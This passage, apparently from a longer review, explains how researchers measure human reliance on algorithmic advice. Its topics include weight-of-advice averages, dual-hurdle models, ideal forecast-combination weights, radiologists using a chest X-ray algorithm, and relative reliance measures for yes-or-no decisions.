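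A model of this kind pulls the estimate for a reviewer with few cases towards the group's average. This protects the reviewer from being judged on a fluke, but it could also hide that a new employee copies the algorithm every time.

### Same average, different behaviour

None of these remedies addresses a more basic problem, which is that very different habits can produce the same average. Suppose two doctors each see ten patients, and for every patient the doctor's first judgment is 40 and the algorithm's output is 70. One doctor settles on 55 for all ten patients. The other stays at 40 for five patients and adopts 70 for the other five. Both doctors have an average weight of advice of 0.5 and a regression slope of 0.5.

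The difference matters to patients, because if the clinic refers everyone whose risk is 60 or more, the first doctor refers nobody and the second refers five. An auditor would also want to ask the second doctor why she adopted the algorithm's figure in those five cases and not in the others.

Soll and Larrick (2009) argue that people revise an estimate by either choosing one of the two numbers, their own or the advice, or averaging them. *In human–machine trust* describes how they plotted the individual weights instead of reporting only the mean, and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. An average weight of 0.3 in earlier research could therefore come from people who moved slightly towards the advice each time, or from people who kept their own estimate 70% of the time and adopted the advice 30% of the time.

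Truncation doesn't seem to explain Soll and Larrick's peaks at 0 and 1. Together the peaks contained about 20% of answers, but only 4.6% of the weights fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

*In human–machine trust* found, by contrast, that most of its participants were best described as moving a constant share of the way from their first estimate to the recommendation. Each participant gave estimates before and after a recommendation on up to 105 similar displays, and saw the correct answer every time. The researchers compared the constant share with two other explanations, in which people move a larger or a smaller share when the recommendation is far away. The constant share fitted best for 63 of the 89 people while the recommendations were accurate, and for 50 of them in a later phase after a spell of poor recommendations.

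The authors conclude that most people were averaging. Their plots support this, but they did not formally test a fourth explanation, in which a person keeps their own judgment on some cases and adopts the advice on others. The task also favours a steady habit, because people who repeatedly judge one kind of display and learn the answer each time can settle on a rule that works. Doctors, by contrast, see varied patients and often wait months for the outcome.

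The GPs were much more likely to choose one estimate, their own or the algorithm's, than to average the two. They ignored the algorithm in 29.0% of answers and adopted its figure in 27.2%. Only 12% of the weights were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the average of 0.54 describes few of the individual answers. Pálfi and colleagues note that the GPs adopted the advice outright two to three times as often as people in earlier studies, most of whom had advice from other people.

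### Modelling the choice separately

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, use a dual-hurdle model, which treats revision as two steps. A person first declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or compromises. Only those who compromise then pick a weight between 0 and 1. The model separately estimates how likely each choice is and how far people move when they compromise. Researchers can then see whether a factor such as the gap between the person's first estimate and the advice affects the choice, the size of the compromise or both.

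The two steps combine into the familiar average:

average weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

The GPs' average weight of advice was 0.54, of which 0.272 comes from answers that adopted the advice. The 43.8% of answers with a weight other than 0 or 1 must have averaged about 0.61 to make up the rest. Without the answers at 0, the overall average would be about 0.76.

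This breakdown helps an organisation that tracks the average over time. Suppose the GPs' average rose from 0.54 to 0.60 after a software update. They might have moved slightly further towards the algorithm's figure when they compromised, or they might have started copying it for six patients in every hundred, where they had previously ignored it. The second change would be a much better reason to look at individual files.

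Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to data from Schultze et al., in which people estimated distances between European capitals. The average weight was low both when the advice was very close to the first estimate and when it was very far away, but the average alone would not have shown that the reasons differed. Close advice had a low weight because people declined it, while distant advice had a low weight because those who compromised moved only a small part of the way toward it.

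Helmer, Ventura and colleagues have since fitted a model of this kind to over 100,000 answers from 49 studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis for a 2026 conference. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But studies and participants varied widely, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. So without looking at the distribution of a particular group's responses, it isn't safe to assume that its reviewers average or that they choose.

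The dual-hurdle model requires exact zeros and ones, which a slider rarely produces. A person who means to stay at 68 but lands on 69 is recorded as having compromised. Typed numbers avoid this, but a form that fills in the first judgment automatically makes staying easiest. Asking people to retype the figure, as the GPs had to, removes that advantage but adds a few seconds per case.

### How far people usually move

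Phillips and colleagues set out to test a finding from an earlier meta-analysis by some of the same researchers. The meta-analysis combined 346 results from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people who gave numerical estimates before and after advice. On average, they moved their estimates 39% of the way towards the advice.

The description of the adviser made the clearest difference. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The difference between poor and neutral was too small to be reliable, so people seem to treat an unknown adviser much like a bad one. Age, gender and national culture did not predict how much weight people gave advice. The researchers could not rule out publication bias, and their checks suggested that the true average may be somewhat lower than 39%.

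The meta-analysis also found that people without informative details about the adviser moved further toward the advice on matters of opinion (55%) than on questions with a correct answer (35%), but this compared separate studies that differed in many other ways. When Phillips and colleagues had the same people judge the same faces, the average weight was higher for age (0.54), which has a correct answer, than for trustworthiness (0.39), which doesn't. Differences between averages from separate studies are therefore weak evidence about what makes people rely on advice.

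This caution applies to the GPs as well. Their average of 0.54 is among the highest in this literature, but that may not be due to the algorithm. The GPs differed from the usual student participants in their training, the question they answered and the quality of the advice, and none received the same estimates from a human adviser for comparison. They also knew in advance that the study was about algorithms, so it may have attracted doctors who like them. Half read a description of how QCancer worked, including that its developers had used data from 2.5 million patients. The description made no reliable difference to how far they moved toward the advice, perhaps because most GPs already thought well of such calculators.

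In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and varied only whether it was labeled as coming from other people or from an algorithm, so any difference in weight had to come from the label. People gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Pálfi and colleagues report that the weights for algorithmic advice in a series of these tasks ranged from 0.35 to 0.45. National security professionals changed their estimates much less, with weights between 0.15 and 0.30, even on topics outside their expertise.

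Rebholz and colleagues found the same result with their mixed-effects regression. *Novel Insights Into the Wisdom of Crowds by Process-Consistent Modeling* (2023) explains that they used the data from Logg, Minson and Moore's fourth experiment, so this confirms the calculation but isn't a new replication. New evidence comes from a study presented at the same conference as Helmer and colleagues' work. It tested purely algorithmic advice and advice that combined human and algorithmic estimates, and also found that people favoured algorithms.

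Himmelstein and Budescu's re-analysis bears more directly on deference. Using the dual-hurdle model, they found that the algorithm label made both laypeople and experts more likely to adopt the advice outright, but did not make their compromises larger. Himmelstein and Budescu regard adoption as a low-effort decision and compromise as a more effortful one. If they are right, the label led some people to adopt the advice without weighing it against their own estimate. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much weight the advice deserved.

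## How much weight the output deserves

The weight of advice measures how far a reviewer moved, but not whether the reviewer should have moved that far. Changes over time have the same problem. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Either justified reliance or deference could explain the fall.

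Follow-up scans don't settle whether the radiologist or the software was right. When radiologists overrode the software to diagnose a clot, neither found one in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologists may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

### The ideal weight

How far a reviewer should move toward an algorithm's estimate depends on how wrong each of them tends to be. Suppose a hospital planner estimates how many minutes each operation will take, then sees an algorithm's estimate and revises. The actual duration, recorded later, is the reference standard. Both the planner and the algorithm are unbiased, meaning that they guess too high about as much as too low. The spread (standard deviation) of the errors is 10 minutes for the planner and 5 for the algorithm. Squaring the spread gives the error variance, which is 100 for the planner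 and 25 for the algorithm.

If the planner puts a weight w on the output and 1 − w on the first judgment, and the two sets of errors are unrelated, then:

error variance of the final judgment = w² × algorithm's variance + (1 − w)² × reviewer's variance

Raising w lets in more of the algorithm's error and less of the planner's. The total is smallest at the point where a small further increase would add as much as it removes, which is where w × the algorithm's variance equals (1 − w) × the reviewer's variance. Rearranging gives the ideal weight:

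ideal weight = reviewer's variance ÷ (reviewer's variance + algorithm's variance)

For the planner, the weight on the algorithm's estimate is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8, so a planner who first says 90 minutes and then sees 120 should settle on 114. The final judgments then have an error variance of 20, a spread of about 4.5 minutes, compared with 5 for the algorithm alone. Even the less accurate estimate therefore improves the result, as long as its errors are independent of the other's.

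According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, Bates and Granger first proposed weights of this kind in 1969, for pairs of forecasts. Their approach also covers errors that go together, as they do when the planner and the algorithm read the same incomplete surgical notes. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, give the formula:

ideal weight = (reviewer's variance − covariance) ÷ (reviewer's variance + algorithm's variance − 2 × covariance)

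The covariance is the correlation between the errors multiplied by both spreads. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.5 × 10 × 5, or 25, and the ideal weight becomes 75 ÷ 75, or 1.0. On average, the planner now repeats the algorithm's full error and adds unrelated errors, so the first judgment contributes only noise and the best policy would be to adopt the output every time.

| Reviewer's spread | Algorithm's spread | Correlation of errors | Ideal weight | A weight of 0.5 is |
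|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | Too little |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Far too little |
| 10 | 10 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.5 | Right |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.2 | Too much |

When the spreads are equal, the ideal weight stays at 0.5 for any correlation between the errors short of a perfect one, though combining the estimates helps less as the correlation rises. Raising the correlation in the second row to 0.7 would give an ideal weight of about 1.2, which would move the final estimate past the output, away from one's own estimate. Frazier and colleagues rule this out by restricting the weight to between 0 and 1.

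An average observed weight is hard to interpret without knowing how the adviser's errors compare with the person's own. For example, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports average weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Those weights would be about right if the adviser's error variance were one and a half times the person's own, and too low if the adviser were more accurate than that.

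The formulas also assume that neither party is biased. If the planner knows that the algorithm's estimates run 10 minutes long, it makes sense to subtract 10 minutes first. A planner who says 90 and sees 120 would then treat the output as 110 and move 0.8 of the 20-minute difference, to 106. An auditor who used the original output would calculate a weight of 16 ÷ 30, or 0.53, and might conclude that the planner had underused the algorithm.

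Another assumption is that errors in either direction do equal harm. An operation that overruns may delay every later patient, while one that finishes early wastes a few minutes. *Forecast combinations* describes work showing that the ideal weights depend strongly on how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

### Choosing, averaging and weighting

A reviewer can choose whichever number seems more accurate, average the two, or *weight* them. Weighting means settling closer to the number that seems more accurate, and how much closer depends on how much better it seems.

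Soll and Larrick built a model to compare choosing one party's estimate with averaging both. The result depends on how much the two parties differ in ability, how likely the person is to recognise the better one, and how much their information overlaps. Averaging usually does better, but choosing is better when one party is much more accurate and the person can easily tell which, especially if both parties share a bias.

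The model left out weighting. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, note that people in Soll and Larrick's experiments chose one estimate in close to half of cases and averaged in about a fifth, so a large share of their answers fitted neither strategy. Bednarik and Schultze compared choosing, averaging and weighting, using the ideal weight for independent, unbiased errors. Someone who knows exactly how accurate both parties are should always weight. The more realistic case is someone who misjudges the difference in accuracy.

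Their formulas give these results for the planner, whose error variance is really four times the algorithm's:

| The planner believes their own error variance is | Weight the planner gives the output | Spread after choosing | Spread after averaging | Spread after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the algorithm's (correct) | 0.80 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 1.3 times the algorithm's | 0.57 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
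| 0.8 times the algorithm's | 0.44 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

In the middle row, the planner knows the algorithm is better but badly underestimates by how much. Choosing is then slightly better than weighting, because a planner who chooses only has to pick the right party. In the last row, the planner mistakenly thinks they are the better judge. Choosing then means ignoring the algorithm, which doubles the spread, while weighting still gives the algorithm some influence. Averaging produces the same result in every row because it doesn't depend on what the planner believes.

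Weighting beats averaging whenever the weight a person uses is closer to the ideal than 0.5 is. The reason is that a wrong weight adds this much to the error variance:

extra variance = (weight used − ideal weight)² × (reviewer's variance + algorithm's variance)

With an ideal weight of 0.8, any weight above 0.5 beats averaging, so the planner only has to realise that the algorithm is better. If the planner's variance were one and a half times the algorithm's, the ideal weight would be 0.6, and the planner's weight would have to fall between 0.5 and 0.7. Averaging is therefore safer when the two are nearly equal. Bednarik and Schultze conclude that weighting is preferable to averaging over a sizeable range of ability differences and misjudgments, and that its advantage over choosing is even larger.

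People don't necessarily use the better strategy even when they know how accurate each party has been. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining two other people's estimates. They had received the same feedback about past accuracy in both situations.

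### Why the ideal weight is hard to know

Few organisations know how large the reviewer's or the algorithm's errors are. Estimating this takes the reviewer's first judgments, the algorithm's outputs and a reference standard for the same cases. For decades, forecasters have often found that a plain average predicts at least as well as a combination with estimated weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes Bates and Granger's weights as performing poorly in practice. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), an estimated weight is often further from the ideal than 0.5 is.

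Frazier and colleagues explain why the advantage of a better weight over a plain average is hard to detect. They simulated two forecasting models for which the ideal weight was 0.25, estimated the weight on half of the data and tested it on the other half. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard test detected this advantage less than half the time. They propose fitting the models and the weight together in one step, which isn't possible when a person takes the place of one of the models.

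An auditor doesn't need the exact weight, because small mistakes in it barely affect accuracy. A planner who used 0.7 instead of 0.8 would have errors with a spread of 4.6 minutes instead of 4.5. A rough estimate of the reviewer's and the algorithm's error sizes is enough to show that a reviewer who moves only 10% of the way towards a much better algorithm is losing a lot of accuracy. It doesn't justify criticising a reviewer for a weight of 0.6 when the calculation gives 0.7.

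A more serious problem is that accuracy varies from case to case. Suppose another algorithm has a spread of 3 minutes on routine operations and 15 on unusual ones, the planner has a spread of 10 on both, and half the operations are routine. The ideal weight on the algorithm is 0.92 for routine operations and 0.31 for unusual ones. A planner who used these two weights would have an overall spread of 6.2 minutes and an average weight of 0.61. The best single weight for all operations is 0.46, which gives a spread of 7.3 minutes. An auditor who compared the planner's average of 0.61 with 0.46 would think the planner was relying too much on the algorithm, even though that planner was more accurate than one who used 0.46 throughout.

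A planner who reversed the weights, giving the output 0.31 on routine operations and 0.92 on unusual ones, would also average 0.61. This planner's spread would be 10.9 minutes, which is worse than ignoring the algorithm. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues that found a milder version of this mistake, in which people relied too much on algorithms when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

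The reviewer may also know something that the algorithm doesn't. A planner who has just heard that the surgeon is training a new assistant has good reason to keep their estimate well above the output that day. Over many cases, such knowledge makes the planner's errors smaller and less like the algorithm's, so the formula accounts for it on average, but it can't show that the output deserves almost no weight on that day.

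### Radiologists and an algorithm that beat most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals weight an output correctly when they have information of their own. They paid teleradiology companies to recruit most of the 227 radiologists and found the rest at a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and used a slider to give the probability of each possible finding. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and an abnormality of the heart or central chest.

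Every radiologist saw the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues varied whether the radiologists also saw probabilities from CheXpert, an academic algorithm from 2019, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and vital signs. The algorithm used only the X-ray.

The researchers used three designs. In one, each radiologist read different patients under each of the four conditions. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under every condition, at least two weeks apart to give them time to forget their earlier answers. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the algorithm and later read them again with it. The two designs with repeated patients provide a first and a final judgment on the same case, and the two-week gap is a way to get both without the reviewer's earlier answer in view.

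Agarwal and colleagues set the correct answers by averaging the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists and counting a finding as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in the experiment therefore means agreement with these experts, who could make the same mistakes as the participants because they looked at the same X-rays. The main results held under several other ways of setting the correct answers, including one that kept only the cases where the experts' answer was clear.

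The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of radiologist and algorithm would score 0.88. Seeing the algorithm's output reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the algorithm's by 18.3%, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did, bringing them 4.0% closer to the experts. The radiologists had useful information that the algorithm lacked, but they failed to exploit the useful information in its output.

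To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled each revision in terms of odds. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. If new and independent evidence makes a finding six times as likely relative to its absence, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. In the model, a person may give such evidence less than its full force:

log of final odds = b × (log of the strength of the algorithm's evidence) + d × (log of the odds from the person's own reading)

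Someone who updates perfectly has b and d both equal to 1, and also counts only what the algorithm adds to their own reading. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, which would move the radiologist in the example from 20% to only about 32%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. The estimate of b varied with the assumptions, but it was no higher than 0.53 in any of the three versions they compared.

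The output sometimes made radiologists worse because they treated the algorithm's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone cannot explain this harm, since a person who adjusts their judgment too little in the right direction still ends up better off than someone who doesn't adjust it.

That mistake can make a person adjust an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding occurs in 10% of patients, and a radiologist who sees signs of it puts the probability at 70% while the algorithm puts it at 30%. She should lower her estimate, because the algorithm would normally give a much higher figure for an image with such clear signs. But if she treats the 30% as a separate opinion, she may raise her estimate, because 30% is three times the usual rate. In the data, when the algorithm's probability was between 20% and 60%,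 radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than they did without it, whereas the model of perfect updating predicts lower ones.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this mistake pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and seeing the output made those readings less accurate. In another 25.1%, the direction was right with no risk of overshooting, and the readings became much more accurate. In the rest, the direction was right but radiologists could overshoot, and the readings became slightly less accurate on average. Overall, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

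These are averages over radiologists who differed considerably, and 48% of them improved with the algorithm. Still, the results suggest that the weight of advice is a poor measure of how well radiologists rely on an algorithm. On average they moved too little, but in more than a fifth of readings they should have moved the other way. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a hospital should usually give a case either to the algorithm or to a radiologist who doesn't see the output. This amounts to choosing, but the hospital would use a rule based on the algorithm's prediction instead of leaving the choice to the radiologist.

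### The wrong amount and the wrong cases

A reviewer can rely on an algorithm too much or too little overall, or about the right amount but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate the losses from these two mistakes for decisions in which the reviewer's final answer is either their own or the algorithm's.

Reviewer B, for example, gave way to the algorithm in 35 of 40 disputes. Suppose that 30 of the 40 disputes were over clear scans, where the algorithm is right 80% of the time, and the other ten were over blurred scans, where B is right 80% of the time.

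- Following the algorithm in every dispute would give 26 correct answers, and never following it would give 14. The better of these, 26, is what Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline.
- A perfect decision maker would follow the algorithm on the clear scans and B's first judgment on the blurred ones, and would get 32 right. This is the rational benchmark. It involves following the algorithm in 30 disputes out of 40, so the appropriate reliance level is 75%.
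- B gave way in 35 disputes, or 87.5%. A decision maker who had to give way that often, but could pick the cases, would add five blurred scans to the 30 clear ones and get 29 right.
- If B gave way on all ten blurred scans and 25 of the clear ones, B would get only 23 right.

The three answers lost between 32 and 29 are the *reliance loss*, which comes from deferring to the algorithm too often. The six lost between 29 and 23 are the *discrimination loss*, which comes from failing to tell good outputs from bad ones. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, here six, to compare experiments. B's losses are therefore 0.5 and 1.0. Teaching B that the algorithm does badly on blurred scans would help more than telling B to trust it less, which would address the smaller loss.

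Guo and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations encouraged people to over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

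In an experiment by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Almost all of them would have done better by always following the AI. Even a perfect decision maker would have gained very little by also using the participants' own answers. The participants had little chance to show good judgment about when to override the AI, because overriding it was hardly ever worthwhile.

The remaining reanalysis uses a study in which Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some answered before they saw the AI's prediction, and others saw it from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have helped people follow the AI about as often as they should, but not recognise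 when it was wrong.

The performance of a perfect decision maker is hard to estimate in these reanalyses because every defendant's profile is different, so nobody can observe how often the AI would be right about that exact profile. Guo and colleagues treated each recorded outcome as if it had been predictable, which exaggerates what anyone could achieve and therefore how far people fell short. They then repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped, which errs in the other direction, and reached the same conclusions.

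The framework doesn't cover numerical estimates, because a reviewer who gives a number can settle between the two answers. Guo and colleagues leave that extension to future work. The same distinction still matters for numerical estimates, as the two planners with an average weight of 0.61 show.

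## Measures for yes-or-no decisions

The weight of advice is only useful if an answer can move part of the way toward the advice. A planner who says 90 minutes and sees 120 can settle on 114. A radiologist who calls a scan clear and then sees the output "suspicious" can only keep her answer or change it, so her weight is 0 or 1. Her average weight over a set of disputes is the switch fraction.

The formula makes even less sense with three or more categories. Someone who diagnoses a cold, sees the algorithm suggest dengue and settles on influenza hasn't moved halfway toward the algorithm's answer. Researchers therefore sort these decisions by whether and how each answer changed.

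### Eight paths

The reviewer's first judgment, the algorithm's output and the reviewer's final judgment can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Suppose a radiologist classifies 200 scans as clear or suspicious, and biopsies and follow-up later establish the correct answers. The table gives the number of scans in each combination and the name that *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) uses for it.

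| First judgment | Output | Final judgment | Cabitza and colleagues' name | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 130 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 28 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 8 |
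| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |

Some of the names are confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" is the path on which the output corrects the radiologist's mistake, though the name suggests a fault. Schemmer and colleagues name only the four middle paths, where the first judgment and the output differ. Two paths have no cases because this radiologist never changed an answer that matched the output.

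### Switching, adopting and resisting

The radiologist disagreed with the algorithm on 60 scans. The algorithm was right on 40 of them and she was right on the other 20. Three measures describe what she did:

- **Switch fraction:** the share of all disputes in which she changed to match the output. She did so in 28 + 8 = 36 of 60, or 0.60.
- **Relative AI reliance:** the share of cases with a wrong first judgment and a right output in which she adopted the output. This is 28 of 40, or 0.70.
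- **Relative self-reliance:** the share of cases with a right first judgment and a wrong output in which she kept her answer. This is 12 of 20, or 0.60.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the two relative measures, and a perfect reviewer would score 1 on both.

The radiologist got 150 scans right on her own (75%) and 170 right after seeing the output (85%). But the algorithm alone also got 170 right. Her total was the same because she rejected 12 of its wrong outputs and 12 of its right ones.

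Neither relative measure shows this by itself, because they cover different numbers of cases. For these 200 scans, she beats the algorithm only if:

relative self-reliance × 20 > (1 − relative AI reliance) × 40

The left side is the number of wrong outputs she catches, and the right side is the number of correct outputs she refuses. The algorithm is right in twice as many disputes as she is, so the left side is larger only if she resists wrong outputs at more than twice the rate at which she refuses correct ones. Her rates are 0.60 and 0.30, so the two sides are equal. If a better algorithm were right in 50 of the 60 disputes, then at the same rates she would catch six of its errors and refuse 15 of its correct outputs.

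The relative measures also show whether she can tell good outputs from bad ones. She switched in 70% of the disputes where the output was right and 40% of those where it was wrong. If she had switched at random, the two rates would be about equal and her two relative scores would add up to about 1 instead of 1.30. The switch fraction can't show this, because a reviewer who switched in 60% of both kinds of dispute would also have a switch fraction of 0.60 but would get only 162 scans right.

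Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need to be reported together, because a reviewer who always gives way to the algorithm scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who never does scores 0 and 1. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) notes that someone who strongly resists an AI may avoid misleading advice but also miss useful corrections. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten reported relative AI reliance, and nine of those also reported relative self-reliance.

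### Technology dominance

Cabitza and colleagues use the term technology dominance for the influence that an AI system can exert on human judgment. Its negative side is automation bias and its positive side is algorithm appreciation. They measure each with an odds ratio, which compares how common two paths are. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, give the formulas, where N is the total number of cases:

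automation bias = [abandoned ÷ (N − abandoned)] ÷ [kept ÷ (N − kept)]

"Abandoned" is the number of right first judgments that the reviewer gave up for a wrong output, and "kept" is the number the reviewer held on to. For the radiologist, the value is (8 ÷ 192) ÷ (12 ÷ 188), or 0.65. A value above 1 would mean she abandoned right answers more often than she kept them.

detrimental algorithmic aversion = [refused ÷ (N − refused)] ÷ [adopted ÷ (N − adopted)]

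Here "refused" and "adopted" are the numbers of right outputs the reviewer refused and adopted after a wrong first judgment. The result is (12 ÷ 188) ÷ (28 ÷ 172), or 0.39. A value below 1 means she adopted right outputs more often than she refused them, which Cabitza and colleagues call positive dominance.

The radiologist gave up eight correct answers, so she still showed automation bias in the ordinary sense of the term, even though she scored 0.65 on the measure.

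Casolin and colleagues argue that the odds ratios and the relative measures capture the same effects, and they prefer the relative measures because they are simpler. An odds ratio of 1 always corresponds to a relative score of 0.5. At other values the two match only approximately, because the odds ratios depend on N. If the radiologist read 800 more easy scans and agreed with the algorithm on all of them, her algorithmic aversion would rise from 0.39 to 0.42, even though she had handled every dispute the same way. For a reviewer who never resists a wrong output, the automation bias ratio requires dividing by zero, but relative self-reliance is 0. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach and two used the dominance approach.

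### What final answers leave out

The other ten experiments used an older approach, which measured reliance mainly by whether the final decision was right. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that end in a wrong final decision. By this measure, the radiologist's over-reliance would be 18 of 30, or 60%, although she had made ten of those 18 mistakes before she saw the output.

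Raees and Papangelis calculate over-reliance differently, dividing the number of right answers that a reviewer gave up by the number of all initial disagreements. By this formula, the radiologist's over-reliance is eight of 60, or 13%. A reader who saw the two figures in separate papers would be unlikely to realize that they describe the same person.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used a similar measure, error recovery, in an experiment in which 100 people attempted difficult visual puzzles. Error recovery is the share of wrong AI predictions for which the participant still found the correct answer. It ranged from 16.2% when the AI's prediction came with an explanation from a language model to 37.5% when it came with probabilities for each option, though the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.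 People without AI support solved 24.6% of the puzzles, so many of the failures to recover were probably on puzzles that the participants couldn't have solved anyway, but without first judgments it is impossible to tell how many. The radiologist's error recovery would be 12 of 30, or 0.40, compared with a relative self-reliance of 0.60.

### When the first judgment already agrees

The relative measures leave out the 140 scans on which the radiologist's first judgment matched the output, because these scans can't show reliance. The output can still matter for them.

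An algorithm can change how sure a reviewer is of her decision without changing the decision itself. If it agrees that a scan is clear, she may skip a second look she would otherwise have taken. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, count such a change in confidence as influence.

Confidence and accuracy can also change separately. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved up to 16 puzzles each in three stages. They answered alone, revised after seeing the AI's prediction, and revised again after seeing an explanation, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction and stayed about the same with the explanation (48.8%). Average confidence barely changed with the prediction (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 with the explanation. These averages combine cases where the AI agreed with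 the person and cases where it didn't, so a rise in one set of cases could hide a fall in the other. An auditor who wants to know how agreement affects confidence needs ratings from before and after the output, analysed separately for the two sets of cases.

The relative measures also ignore mistakes that the reviewer and the algorithm share. If the radiologist scored a perfect 1 on both measures, she would still be wrong on the ten scans that she and the algorithm had both initially got wrong. Some designs can reduce these shared mistakes, but neither relative measure would show the improvement. Ma and colleagues had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, before and after AI assistance. Depending on the participant, the AI recommended a category, presented evidence for and against each category as an "analyser", or argued against the person's choice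 as a "devil's advocate". When the AI was only 65% accurate, the analyser and the devil's advocate both led to better decisions than a recommendation did on items that the person and the AI had both got wrong.

A reviewer's first judgment can also agree with a model because of the model's earlier outputs. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, participants judged 60 fictitious patients with help from a model trained mostly on dengue cases. As they went on, they chose dengue more often even before seeing the model's advice on the current patient. The model had influenced their first judgments, which may explain some of their agreement with it. An analyst who sets aside cases of initial agreement as uninformative would miss this influence, and should also check whether first judgments drift towards the model's output over time.

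### Few disputes and uncertain scores

The radiologist's relative self-reliance of 0.60 is based on only 20 scans. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78, which is too wide to tell whether she usually resists wrong outputs. Her relative AI reliance is based on 40 scans, so its interval is a little narrower, from 0.55 to 0.82. This problem gets worse as the algorithm improves. If the algorithm were wrong on 3% of scans instead of 15%, she would have to read about 1,000 scans to encounter 20 such disputes, which matters for monitoring individual reviewers in a live service.

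Experiments often have even fewer disputes per person. Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 images, with advice from an AI that was right on seven. Before seeing the advice, people were right about 60% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, each person had only about three cases for each relative measure, and one different answer would change a score by about a third.

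Pooling everyone's cases gives a larger sample, but it also gives more weight to people who make more mistakes. Casolin and colleagues illustrate this with two people who are each wrong once when the AI is right. One keeps the wrong answer and the other adopts the AI's, so the pooled relative AI reliance is 0.50. If the second person makes two such mistakes and adopts the AI's answer both times, the pooled score rises to 0.67, although neither person's habits have changed.

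Their solution is to calculate each person's scores separately and then average them. For a person who never disagreed with the AI, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and Casolin and colleagues assign a score of 50%. This seems a poor choice, since it treats missing evidence as evidence of moderate reliance. It would be better to leave the score blank and report how many people had none.

The switch fraction needs only the three recorded answers, but the relative measures also need a reference standard. Experimenters know the correct answers in advance, but a hospital may learn them mainly for patients whose scans the radiologist finally called suspicious, because those patients get biopsies. If she changes "suspicious" to "clear" because of the algorithm's output, a mistake may go unnoticed for years. Relative measures based only on biopsied patients would leave out these cases.

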